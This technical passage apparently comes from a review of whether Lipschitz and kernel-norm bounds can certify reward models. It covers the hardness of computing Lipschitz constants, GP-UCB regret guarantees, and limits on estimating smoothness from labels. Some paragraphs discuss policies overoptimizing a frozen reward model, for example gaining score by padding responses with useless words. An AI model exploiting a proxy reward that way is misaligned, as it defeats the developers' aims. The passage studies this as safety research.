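Normalization also has a steep slope where a vector's coordinates are almost equal, because it divides the vector by their spread. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero, but with the common choice of $10^{-5}$, the magnification can still reach about 316.

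The bound also grows exponentially with depth. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input, so a block with slope $s$ can multiply the overall slope by $1+s$. A model with 32 layers has two such blocks per layer, or 64 in total. Even if every block had a slope of only 1, the bound would be $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. It would guarantee a change in score below 1 only for inputs closer together than about $5 \times 10^{-20}$, which makes it useless in practice.

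Researchers have therefore redesigned the components. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes attention based on negative squared distances, whose bound worsens with sequence length, and LipsFormer, which uses scaled cosine similarity and a gentler normalization. LipsFormer also multiplies each block's output by a weight before adding it to the block's input. With a weight of 1/64, the 64 blocks of slope 1 in the example above would multiply the overall slope by at most $(1+1/64)^{64}$, or about 2.7. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no known transformer has certificates that cover input changes as large as those certified for convolutional image networks, and these designs are more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

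### How hard it is to find the true slope

A tight bound is hard to obtain even for a network without attention. Any ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, and its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope on any region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists the regions in roughly $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer, $\ell$ the number of layers and $d$ the number of inputs. For 100 neurons per layer, three layers and ten inputs, that is $10^{40}$ steps.

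Complexity theory studies whether a much faster algorithm could exist. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. The table lists the main results for ReLU networks, including one for networks that take a single number as input, from *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026). In the table, $N$ is the size of the network's description and $f$ can be any function.

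| Network | What no algorithm can do | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Find the exact constant in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Scaman and Virmaux |
| Three layers | Approximate it in polynomial time within a factor that grows almost as fast as $N$ | P ≠ NP | Jordan and Dimakis |
| Three layers | Approximate it in polynomial time within any factor | P ≠ NP | Froese and colleagues, from their 2025 work |
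| One input, many layers | Approximate it in polynomial time within a factor below 22/21 | P ≠ NP | Li and colleagues |
| Two layers, $d$ inputs | Find it in time $f(d)$ times a fixed power of $N$ | FPT ≠ W[1] | Froese and colleagues |
| Two layers, $d$ inputs | Find it in time $f(d)\cdot N^{o(d)}$ | Exponential Time Hypothesis (refuted) | Froese and colleagues |

The hardness result for any approximation factor has a short proof. It is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network $g$ ever gives a positive output. Adding one more ReLU turns $g(x)$ into $\max(0, g(x))$. In the networks that the proof constructs, this function is flat if $g$ is never positive and has a nonzero slope somewhere if $g$ is ever positive. Even an estimate of the maximum slope that could be wrong by a factor of a million would have to be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so computing it would decide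 whether $g$ is ever positive.

Li and colleagues show that a deep network's steepest slope can be hard to approximate even when the network has few inputs. Two neurons can compute a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it $n$ times gives a sawtooth with $2^n$ straight pieces. Their construction matches each small interval of the input to one setting of $n$ true-or-false variables, and makes the slope there proportional to the number of logical conditions the setting satisfies. The steepest slope then gives the largest number of conditions any setting can satisfy, and approximating that number within a factor below 22/21 is already known to be NP-hard.

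### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm that also counts the solutions, with a proof formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

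$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for $n$ variables and $m$ conditions. This eventually beats $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$, but it is far from polynomial, so P ≠ NP remains open and the first four rows of the table stand. Jordan and Dimakis originally stated their theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Froese and colleagues restate it as an NP-hardness result.

The last row is no longer supported, and neither is the claim that listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method. The proof by Froese and colleagues converts the search for a clique, a set of $k$ mutually connected nodes in a graph, into a slope calculation for a network with about $k$ inputs. That conversion is still valid, so a much faster way to calculate slopes would give a much faster way to find cliques. Until October, the hypothesis was grounds for ruling out the faster clique search.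 Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, and the last row still follows if the clique bound is assumed directly.

The row above it requires only FPT ≠ W[1], which means roughly that some problems, such as clique, require an exponent of $N$ that grows with the parameter. FPT ≠ W[1] used to follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but now has to be conjectured separately.

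None of this makes slopes easier to compute in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

### Bounds for particular networks

NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm that succeeds on every network, including those built to encode logic puzzles, but it doesn't show that a trained reward model is one of the hard cases. The product of the norms is always a valid upper bound for an ordinary ReLU network, but the theorems rule out a general guarantee that a quickly calculated bound is close to the true value.

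Developers can also choose a network that is easy to bound. Froese and colleagues prove that for input-convex networks, which allow only nonnegative weights after the first layer, the exact constant can be computed in polynomial time if distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. A more flexible option is to keep the norm of every matrix at or below 1 during training. The product bound is then at most 1, and its looseness matters much less. However, the restricted network may not be able to learn to score responses well.

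That obstacle is serious when the target itself is steep. Suppose one wrong token moves a program by a distance of 0.1 and lowers its value from 1 to 0. A proxy with slope at most 2 can change by no more than 0.2 between the two versions, so its errors on them add up to at least 0.8. The limit on slope therefore guarantees an error of at least 0.4 on one of the versions.

### A smooth score can still be wrong

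A certified slope guarantees that the score cannot jump when the input moves only slightly. With $L_2 = 9$, replacing a token by one whose embedding is 0.05 away changes the score by at most 0.45. The bound may be much looser for inserting a token, because an insertion shifts every later token by one position and so may move the input a long way.

The certificate, combined with a slope limit on the target, also limits the gap around validation cases, but a loose bound makes this limit much weaker. If $L_1 = 1$ and $L_2 = 9$, the gap's slope is at most 10. A gap of 0.4 at some input then guarantees a gap of at least 0.2 only within distance 0.02 of that input. If the gap's slope were at most 1, the guarantee would extend to distance 0.2. In ten dimensions, the smaller neighbourhood has one ten-billionth of the volume of the larger one, so validation data are much less likely to fall inside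 it.

Without an assumption about the target, a certified bound on the reward network's slope is no evidence that its scores are accurate. For example, a network that gives every response the same score has a slope of zero. More realistically, suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every extra word. If distance is the number of words added, the slope in this direction is only 0.01, but a policy can still gain 10 points by adding a thousand useless words.

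## Kernel-norm bounds and the guarantees of Bayesian optimization

Under a slope limit, each label constrains the target separately, and the constraint weakens with distance. Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for maximizing functions that take a lot of resources to evaluate, relies on a stronger assumption, a limit on the function's kernel norm, which is a measure of complexity. This assumption lets all the labels inform a prediction jointly. The resulting theorems bound regret, the quantity a developer optimizing a proxy would most like to bound. But they also assume that the optimizer can keep measuring the target, and a policy trained against a fixed reward model gets no new measurements of it.

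### Predicting from similar cases

A kernel is a function $k(z,z')$ that assigns a similarity to any two inputs, where an input is again a prompt together with a response. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(z,z')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at distance $\ell$ and 0.01 at distance $3\ell$. A valid kernel must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that for any inputs $z_i$ and any numbers $a_i$ the sum $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(z_i,z_j)$ is never negative. All kernels below have $k(z,z)=1$.

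Gaussian-process regression uses a kernel to predict an unknown function $f$. It treats the values of $f$ at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian random variables with mean 0 and covariance $k(z,z')$, so similar inputs probably have similar values. Suppose that $t$ inputs have noisy labels $y = (y_1,\dots,y_t)$. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities among these inputs, $k_t(z)$ the list of their similarities to a new input $z$, and $\lambda$ the assumed noise variance. Bayes' rule then gives a prediction and a standard deviation:

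$$\mu_t(z) = k_t(z)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_t(z)^2 = 1 - k_t(z)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1} k_t(z).$$

For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and suppose that one response has ten labels averaging 0.8. For a response with similarity 0.9 to it, the prediction is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.51. At similarity 0.1, the prediction is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.995, almost the same as with no data. The standard deviation depends only on which inputs have labels, so labels that contradict the predictions do not increase it.

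### The kernel norm

Human judgement is not a random draw from a Gaussian process, and the theory doesn't need it to be. It can treat $f$ as a fixed function and use the Gaussian process only for calculation. The assumption is then that the kernel norm of $f$, written $\|f\|_k$, is at most some number $B$. For a function built from the kernel,

$$f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(z,z_i), \qquad \|f\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j\, k(z_i,z_j).$$

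These functions and their limits form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A single bump of height 3 has norm 3.

The norm is large if the function changes a lot between similar inputs. If $f$ is 1 at one input and 0 at another, and the two inputs have similarity $\kappa$, its norm is at least $1/\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. This bound is 2.3 for $\kappa = 0.9$, 7.1 for $\kappa = 0.99$ and 22 for $\kappa = 0.999$.

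The norm also grows with the amount of unrelated detail. If $n$ inputs have no similarity to one another, and $f$ is 1 at half of them and −1 at the rest, the norm of $f$ is at least $\sqrt n$. A bound of $B = 10$ therefore allows at most 100 such inputs, while a slope limit allows any number if they are far enough apart. A target that covers thousands of unrelated topics may therefore need a large $B$ even if it changes gently within each topic.

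A norm bound also limits how much $f$ can differ between two inputs. The space has an inner product with the property that $f(z) = \langle f, k(z,\cdot)\rangle$, which is why its name includes "reproducing". Subtracting the same expression for $z'$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|f(z)-f(z')| = |\langle f,\; k(z,\cdot)-k(z',\cdot)\rangle| \le B\,\|k(z,\cdot)-k(z',\cdot)\|_k .$$

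The square of the last norm is $k(z,z) - 2k(z,z') + k(z',z')$, or $2 - 2k(z,z')$, so

$$|f(z)-f(z')| \le B\sqrt{2\,(1-k(z,z'))}.$$

This is a Lipschitz condition with constant $B$ and the square root as the distance. With cosine similarity as the kernel, this distance is the Euclidean distance between normalized embeddings, so the same problem with negation arises. If the target is 1 for the sentence about polar bear DNA and 0 for its negation, and their similarity is 0.94, then $B$ must be at least 2.9, which is again too loose to rule out any value for the paraphrase.

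### The confidence band

A bound on the norm turns the prediction into a guarantee. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every input $z$ and every number of labels $t$,

$$|f(z)-\mu_t(z)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(z), \qquad \beta_t = B + s\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_t + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}.$$

This $\beta_t$ is unrelated to the earlier $\beta$, which measured the strength of optimization. Each label is the true value plus noise with mean zero, and $s$ limits the size of the noise. The information gain $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ labels could reveal about $f$. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be slightly above 1.

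The bound $B$ appears in $\beta_t$ because the method pulls predictions towards zero, which can cause an error of up to $B\sigma_t(z)$ even without noise. The rest of $\beta_t$ covers the noise. More labels reduce $\sigma_t$ near the labelled points but don't change $B$.

Suppose that $B = 10$ and a policy produces a response with no similarity to any labelled one. Every entry of $k_t(z)$ is zero, so the prediction is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The band then runs at least from −10 to 10, and with $s = 1$, $\gamma_t = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it runs from −17 to 17. The norm bound alone implies $|f(z)| \le 10$, so the labels add no information about this response, and the width of the band correctly reflects that. A reward model might give the same response a score of 5, with no sign that the score lacks support.

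The band holds at all inputs simultaneously, as the intervals from a slope limit do. It also holds if earlier labels influenced which inputs were labelled later.

A developer could instead apply the theorem to the gap, using the proxy's errors on validation cases as labels. If the gap has a norm of at most 2 and a distant response scores 5, the response's true value lies between 3 and 7. This bound would be much more useful, but it assumes that the proxy is never wrong by more than 2 on any response, and overoptimization gives reason to doubt that.

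### How GP-UCB chooses what to measure

The best-known algorithm with a guarantee of this kind is the Gaussian process upper confidence bound algorithm (GP-UCB), which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed. It repeats four steps:

1. Calculate $\mu_{t-1}$ and $\sigma_{t-1}$ from the labels collected so far.
2. Find the input $z_t$ with the highest upper edge, $\mu_{t-1}(z)+\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(z)$.
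3. Measure the true function at $z_t$, which gives a noisy label $y_t$.
4. Add the label to the data and return to step 1.

An input can have a high upper edge because its predicted value is high or because little is known about it. Always choosing the input with the highest prediction would tend to leave the search stuck at a local maximum. Srinivas and colleagues used the algorithm to find the warmest of 46 sensors in a building and the most congested of 357 sites on a California highway. It did about as well as the best existing method.

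They measure performance by cumulative regret, the total value lost over $T$ rounds by not choosing the best input $z^*$ every time:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(z^*)-f(z_t)\big).$$

If $\mathrm{Reg}_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round tends to zero. For functions with $\|f\|_k \le B$ and noise never larger than $s$, Srinivas and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $T$,

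$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \le \beta_T\sqrt{C\,T\,\gamma_T}, \qquad \beta_t^2 = 2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta), \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+s^{-2})}.$$

Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows as $\sqrt T\,(B\sqrt{\gamma_T}+\gamma_T)$. The constants are large. With $B = 10$, $\gamma_t = 20$, $s = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $t = 1{,}000$, this $\beta_t$ is about 2,400, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's later formula gives 17.

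### Information gain

The information gain $\gamma_T$ is the most that labels at $T$ inputs could reveal about a function drawn from the Gaussian process. If $K_A$ is the matrix of similarities among the inputs in a set $A$, then

$$\gamma_T = \max_{|A|=T}\ \tfrac12\ln\det\!\big(I+s^{-2}K_A\big).$$

For 1,000 labels with $s = 1$, the expression after the maximum is 3.5 if all the labels fall on one input and 347 if they fall on 1,000 unrelated inputs. In the second case, it grows in proportion to the number of labels. A kernel under which many inputs are unrelated therefore has a high information gain, and each label then reveals little about the rest of the function.

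*Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (Lee and Javidi, 2025) collects and extends the known growth rates. In the table, $d$ is the number of input coordinates. A smaller value of the Matérn kernel's parameter $\nu$ allows rougher functions.

| Kernel | Upper bound on $\gamma_T$, up to a constant | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d\ln T$ | Srinivas and colleagues |
| Squared exponential | $(\ln T)^{d+1}$ | Srinivas and colleagues |
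| Rational quadratic | $(\ln T)^{d+1}$ | Lee and Javidi |
| Matérn, $\nu \ge 1$ | $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}(\ln T)^{2\nu/(2\nu+d)}$ | Lee and Javidi |

For the squared exponential kernel, regret grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$. Under a Lipschitz condition alone, the rate is $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, or $T^{0.92}$ for ten coordinates, so the stronger assumption helps a great deal in the long run. But it can take a very large number of labels for this advantage to appear, because the logarithmic factor $(\ln T)^{d+1}$ is more than a trillion with ten coordinates and a million labels.

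For the Matérn kernel, $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ grows more slowly than $T$ only if $d < 2\nu$, which means fewer than five coordinates for the common choice $\nu = 2.5$. *A Domain-Shrinking based Bayesian Optimization Algorithm with Order-Optimal Regret Performance* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2020) avoids this problem with an algorithm that progressively discards poor regions. The algorithm's regret grows only as $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, up to logarithmic factors. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) improves the analysis of GP-UCB itself.

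Such improvements are limited, because for the Matérn kernel no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With $\nu = 2.5$ and $d = 100$ coordinates, halving the guaranteed average regret would take about $2^{42}$ (more than four trillion) times as many measurements. Language-model embeddings usually have more than 100 coordinates, so a norm bound with this kernel would have little practical use unless the target depended on only a few of them.

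*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves that GP-UCB's regret grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when $f$ is a random draw from a known Gaussian process with a sufficiently smooth Matérn kernel. This assumption is different from a norm bound, not a weaker one, because such a draw almost surely has an infinite norm.

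### Why the regret guarantee needs fresh measurements

The regret theorem depends on step 3, in which the algorithm measures the true function at the input it has just chosen.

Suppose the band holds. The best input $z^*$ has a value no higher than its own upper edge, and the algorithm chose $z_t$ because no upper edge is higher than that of $z_t$. The value of $z_t$ is at least its lower edge. The loss in round $t$ is therefore at most the width of the band at the chosen input:

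$$f(z^*)-f(z_t) \le 2\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(z_t).$$

A large loss is thus possible only where the uncertainty is large. But the algorithm then measures $f$ at that input, and the label is informative because the uncertainty was large. The total information from all the labels is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\!\big(1+s^{-2}\sigma_{t-1}(z_t)^2\big) \le \gamma_T .$$

If $\gamma_T$ grows slowly, the algorithm cannot keep choosing inputs with large uncertainty. Adding up the losses with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the theorem.

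Without new labels, $\sigma$ never changes, so the sum of information no longer limits the losses. For an input unlike any labelled one, the bound on the loss is $2\beta_t$, which is at least 20 when $B = 10$. This bound is the same in every round, so the bound on total regret grows in proportion to $T$.

For example, suppose $\beta_t$ stays at 10 and $\lambda$ is 1. A well-studied response has prediction 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, so its upper edge is 1.9. An unfamiliar response, unrelated to the first, has prediction 0 and standard deviation 1, so its upper edge is 10, but its true value is −5. GP-UCB chooses the unfamiliar response and, if the label is exactly −5, its upper edge falls to 4.6. A second such label lowers it to 2.4 and a third to 1.3, after which the algorithm returns to the well-studied response. An optimizer that followed the same rule without collecting labels would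 keep choosing the unfamiliar response forever.

Training against a frozen reward model has the same problem as the version without labels. An ordinary policy follows the proxy's score instead of an upper edge, but an overrated response still keeps its high score however often the policy produces it. Iterated RLHF is closer to GP-UCB because it labels the policy's own responses after each round. The theorem still doesn't apply, since the policy doesn't choose responses by the upper edge of a valid band.

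The reward model cannot replace the missing measurements. If step 3 queries the reward model, the function $f$ in the theorem is the proxy, and low regret means the search has found responses with nearly the highest possible proxy score, which would be very efficient overoptimization. A developer also cannot treat the proxy's errors as noise in measurements of the target, because the theorem requires zero-mean noise and a proxy may overrate the same kind of response every time.

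For a frozen reward model, therefore, only the confidence band carries over. It supports a cautious strategy, which is to choose the response $\hat z$ with the highest lower edge. For any other response $z$,

$$f(\hat z) \ge \mu(\hat z)-\beta\sigma(\hat z) \ge \mu(z)-\beta\sigma(z) \ge f(z)-2\beta\sigma(z),$$

so the strategy loses at most $2\beta\sigma(z)$ compared with $z$. With $\beta = 17$ and $\sigma(z) = 0.02$, that is 0.68, though with $\lambda = 1$ it takes about 2,500 labels on $z$ itself to make $\sigma(z)$ so small. If the best response is unlike anything labelled, the guarantee allows a loss of 34. The strategy protects against choosing an overrated response, but it cannot promise to find the best one.

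The theorem for the band also requires each label to be a noisy value of the function. Reward models mostly learn from pairwise comparisons, so a developer would need either numerical ratings or a version of the theorem that handles comparisons.

### All the content is in the value of $B$

The assumption that the target has a finite norm can be empty, for much the same reason that "the reward is Lipschitz" can be. Texts up to a given length form a finite set. A kernel is strictly positive definite if the similarity matrix $K$ for any distinct inputs is invertible, as it is for the squared exponential kernel when distinct texts have distinct embeddings. Let $h$ be any list of values for the inputs. Setting $\alpha = K^{-1}h$ in the formula $f(z)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(z,z_i)$ gives a function with exactly those values, and its norm is

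$$\sqrt{h^\top K^{-1}h},$$

which is finite. No other function in the space with those values has a smaller norm. Every possible target on the set therefore has a finite norm, and only a specific value of $B$ can exclude any of them.

The five summaries in the earlier table show how much the choice of $B$ matters. Suppose for simplicity that they have no similarity to one another. The norm is then the square root of the sum of the squared values, which is 6.2 for Target A and 41 for Target B. With $B = 10$, the assumption allows Target A and excludes Target B, and with $B = 50$ it allows both. The three labelled values only require $B$ to be at least 2.2. Even $B = 10$ would allow a value of −9 for the summary with invented sources, as long as the terse list had a value near zero.

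Labels can rule out a value of $B$ if fitting them requires a larger norm, but they cannot confirm one, and estimating $B$ from them is a separate problem. A developer with exact labels must still choose a value. In *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret in Noise-Free Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025), the algorithm takes $B$ as an input even though there is no noise. A very large $B$ is safe but widens the band. *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) obtains an error bound whose polynomial dependence on $B$ matches the known lower bound, so a better proof could not remove most of the penalty for a large $B$.

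A value of $B$ also has meaning only for a specific kernel. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) points out that the usual guarantees require the kernel's parameters, such as the length scale $\ell$, to be known in advance. With a shorter length scale, fewer inputs count as similar, so the same $B$ describes a different set of functions.

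### Kernels from neural networks

Choosing a kernel for text by hand is difficult, but a neural network can supply one. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the network's output at input $z$ with respect to its weights, taken at the random initial weights. Two inputs are similar if the same small change to the weights moves their outputs together. The neural tangent kernel measures this similarity with the inner product of $g(z)$ and $g(z')$, suitably scaled, in the limit of infinite width. A very wide network can fit its training data with tiny changes to its weights, so its output stays almost linear in them, and training it closely resembles regression with this kernel.

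In *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, Zhou, Li and Gu (2019) use this idea in the NeuralUCB algorithm. In each of $T$ rounds, the algorithm is given $K$ options, chooses one and observes its noisy reward. Like GP-UCB, it chooses the option with the highest upper confidence bound, but it gets the prediction from a neural network and the uncertainty from the network's gradients. Zhou and colleagues say they assume only that the reward function is bounded.

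However, their regret bound contains a number $S$ that must satisfy

$$S \ge \sqrt{2\,h^\top H^{-1}h},$$

where $h$ lists the true rewards of all $TK$ options and $H$ is their neural tangent kernel matrix. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the smallest norm of any function with those rewards. So $S$ has the role of $B$, and the algorithm takes it as an input. They need no explicit norm assumption because $H$ is invertible and the set of options is finite, which makes the norm finite but not necessarily small.

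For some reward functions, the resulting bound is useless. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) shows that the bound grows at least in proportion to $T$ if $h$ has a substantial component along every eigenvector of $H$. Total regret can never exceed $T$ anyway, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm may still perform well in these cases, since the paper shows only that the bound grows this fast, not that the regret does.

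The best known bound on information gain for the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network grows roughly as $T^{(d-1)/d}$, which makes the original type of regret bound grow faster than $T$ when $d$ is greater than 2. According to *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022), a later variant, SupNeuralUCB, solved this problem by reducing the regret bound to about $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. With 20 coordinates ($d = 20$), that bound still grows roughly as $T^{0.975}$.

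The proof for NeuralUCB also requires a network whose width grows at least as $T^7L^{21}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. For 10,000 rounds and two layers, this is about $2\times10^{34}$, before constants and logarithms. Zhou and colleagues used a width of 20 for their experiments of that length and 100 for longer ones. They note that the requirement is probably much stricter than necessary. NeuralUCB also outperformed a variant that kept the gradients fixed at their initial values, as in regression with a fixed kernel. The network therefore seems to have benefited from learning new features, which it can't do under the proof's assumptions because the weights stay close to their initial values.

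Reward models for language models are even further from these conditions. They are transformers, not the fully connected networks the theorem covers, and they usually start from a pretrained language model instead of random weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model of typical size, has a width of 4,096. The reward model also receives no new observations of the target during policy training, whereas NeuralUCB receives one every round.

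A developer could still calculate gradients at the pretrained weights and use their inner products as a kernel. Given numerical labels and a correct value of $B$, Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem would give a valid band, since it doesn't depend on where the kernel comes from. But the band would be centred on the kernel's prediction, and the reward model's score could lie far outside it. The developer would also need a bound on the norm of human judgement under this kernel, which can't be derived from the reward model's architecture or weights.

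## Whether data can reveal how smooth the target is

A developer who needs a value for the slope limit $L$ or the norm bound $B$ might try to estimate it from the labels, since a reward model's weights don't determine how rough human judgement is. But labels can only put a lower bound on the target's roughness, not an upper bound.

### Observed roughness is a lower bound

Suppose two responses at distance 0.2 have exact values 0.9 and 0.3. The target's Lipschitz constant is then at least 3. More labels can raise this lower bound if they show a steeper slope, but they can't reduce it.

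The kernel norm, which measures complexity relative to a chosen similarity function, behaves the same way. Let $g$ be the minimum-norm interpolant, the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the exact labels. Any other function $f$ that fits the labels differs from $g$ by a function orthogonal to it, so

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \|g\|_k^2 + \|f-g\|_k^2.$$

A developer can compute $\|g\|_k$ from the labels, and it is a lower bound on the target's norm. The last term could have any size. Adding a bump of height $c$ to $g$ at a response with no similarity to any labelled one leaves every label unchanged and adds $c^2$ to the squared norm. This is how Target B can have a norm of 41 when the three labelled summaries require only 2.2.

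The unknown term also appears in the error bound for exact labels, which Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give as

$$|f(z)-g(z)| \le \sigma(z)\sqrt{\|f\|_k^2-\|g\|_k^2}.$$

Here $\sigma(z)$ is the standard deviation from Gaussian-process regression without noise. If $B = 10$ and the interpolant has norm 6, the error is at most $8\sigma(z)$, compared with $10\sigma(z)$ from the norm bound alone. The labels tighten the bound, but only if $B$ is given.

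Data can therefore refute either assumption. An interpolant with norm 12 would rule out $B = 10$, whereas one with norm 6 is compatible with every $B$ above 6.

Optimization software often doesn't account for this asymmetry. It usually sets the kernel's length scale, the distance over which inputs count as similar, to the value that makes the observed data most probable. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, show how this can fail on a function with one narrow peak. Five observations that miss the peak make the function look smooth, so the optimizer settles on a long length scale and keeps evaluating the function at 1. With the right length scale, it explores further and finds the maximum at 0.3.

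### Low's theorem

Mark Low proved in 1997 that, in general, a confidence band cannot automatically stay wide when the target is rough and narrow when it is smooth. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands*, state the theorem for an unknown probability density on the interval from 0 to 1, given $n$ independent samples from it.

Functions of smoothness order $q$ between 0 and 1 satisfy $|f(x)-f(y)| \le M|x-y|^q$ for some size limit $M$. Order 1 roughly corresponds to a Lipschitz condition, and higher orders put similar limits on derivatives. If the statistician knows the order, the narrowest possible band has a width proportional to

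$$w_n(q) = \left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{q/(2q+1)}.$$

Now suppose the order is either $q_0$ or a larger value $q_1$, and the statistician doesn't know which. A band is honest at level $\alpha$ if, for large enough $n$, it contains the whole function with probability of at least about $1-\alpha$, whichever function in the rougher class is the true one. Low's theorem states that for every honest band $C_n$ with $\alpha<1$,

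$$\sup_{f\ \text{of order}\ q_1} \frac{\mathbb E_f|C_n|}{w_n(q_1)} \to \infty,$$

where $|C_n|$ is the band's greatest width. The band cannot shrink at the rate that smooth functions would allow.

Armstrong (2020), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, notes that the best honest band shrinks only at the rate for the roughest functions it must cover, even when the true function is much smoother. With a million samples, $w_n$ is 0.011 for order 2 and 0.024 for order 1. A statistician who cannot exclude order 1 has to accept the slower rate, and the ratio between the two widths grows with $n$.

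This is because some rough functions are almost indistinguishable from smooth ones. Hoffmann and Nickl's proof of a related result starts with a flat density and adds a wiggle at one of many possible positions. If the wiggle is small enough, no test can reliably detect it from $n$ samples. An honest band has to cover the wiggle when it is present, and since the data look much the same without it, the band has to be nearly as wide when it is absent.

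Estimation does not have this problem, because some estimators achieve the best possible error rate for either order of smoothness without needing the order as an input. A predictor can therefore be very accurate on a smooth target even though nobody can establish from the data how accurate it is.

Hoffmann and Nickl show that honest adaptive bands become possible again if rough functions that lie too close to a smooth one are excluded. The necessary separation is of order $w_n(q_0)$. In effect, the statistician assumes that any roughness is large enough to detect. Without this exclusion, a band can still satisfy a weaker guarantee, that it eventually covers each fixed function with the required probability as the sample grows. But the sample size at which this starts depends on the unknown function, so the guarantee is no use for any particular data set.

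Knowing the order would not be enough either. Hoffmann and Nickl prove that, for orders below 1, the width of an honest band must grow with a power of $M$. They conclude that reliably estimating $M$, which has the same role as $L$ in a Lipschitz condition, requires further assumptions.

### Assuming that coarse and fine detail are alike

One such assumption is self-similarity, which requires a function to be about as rough at small scales as at large ones. Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, splits a function into layers of increasingly fine detail, where layer $j$ contains features of width about $2^{-j}$. Let $f_{j,\rho j}$ be the part of $f$ in layers $j$ to $\rho j$. The condition is

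$$\|f_{j,\rho j}\|_{C^q} \ge \varepsilon M \quad\text{for every } j \ge j_0,$$

where the norm measures the size of the detail relative to what smoothness order $q$ allows, and $M$ is the upper limit on that norm for the whole function. So every such range of layers must contain detail of at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. A statistician can then infer the fine detail, which the data are too sparse to show, from coarser detail that they do show.

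Under this condition, Bull constructs honest bands that adapt to both the order and $M$. He also proves that relaxing the condition even slightly, by letting the significant layers occur less often, makes such bands impossible.

Bull argues that self-similar functions are typical. If each component of detail is drawn independently and uniformly from its permitted range, the function satisfies the condition for some $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ with probability one. However, the band requires particular values of $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$, and for any particular choice, the function has a positive probability of violating the condition. There is also little reason to think of human judgement as a random draw of this kind. A target that changes gently with topic and style but jumps when one token breaks a program has little coarse detail and a lot of fine detail, so it would probably violate the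 condition unless $\varepsilon$ were tiny.

A tiny $\varepsilon$ makes the band wide. Armstrong proves that the width of any adaptive band must include a factor proportional to

$$\varepsilon^{-1/(2q+1)}.$$

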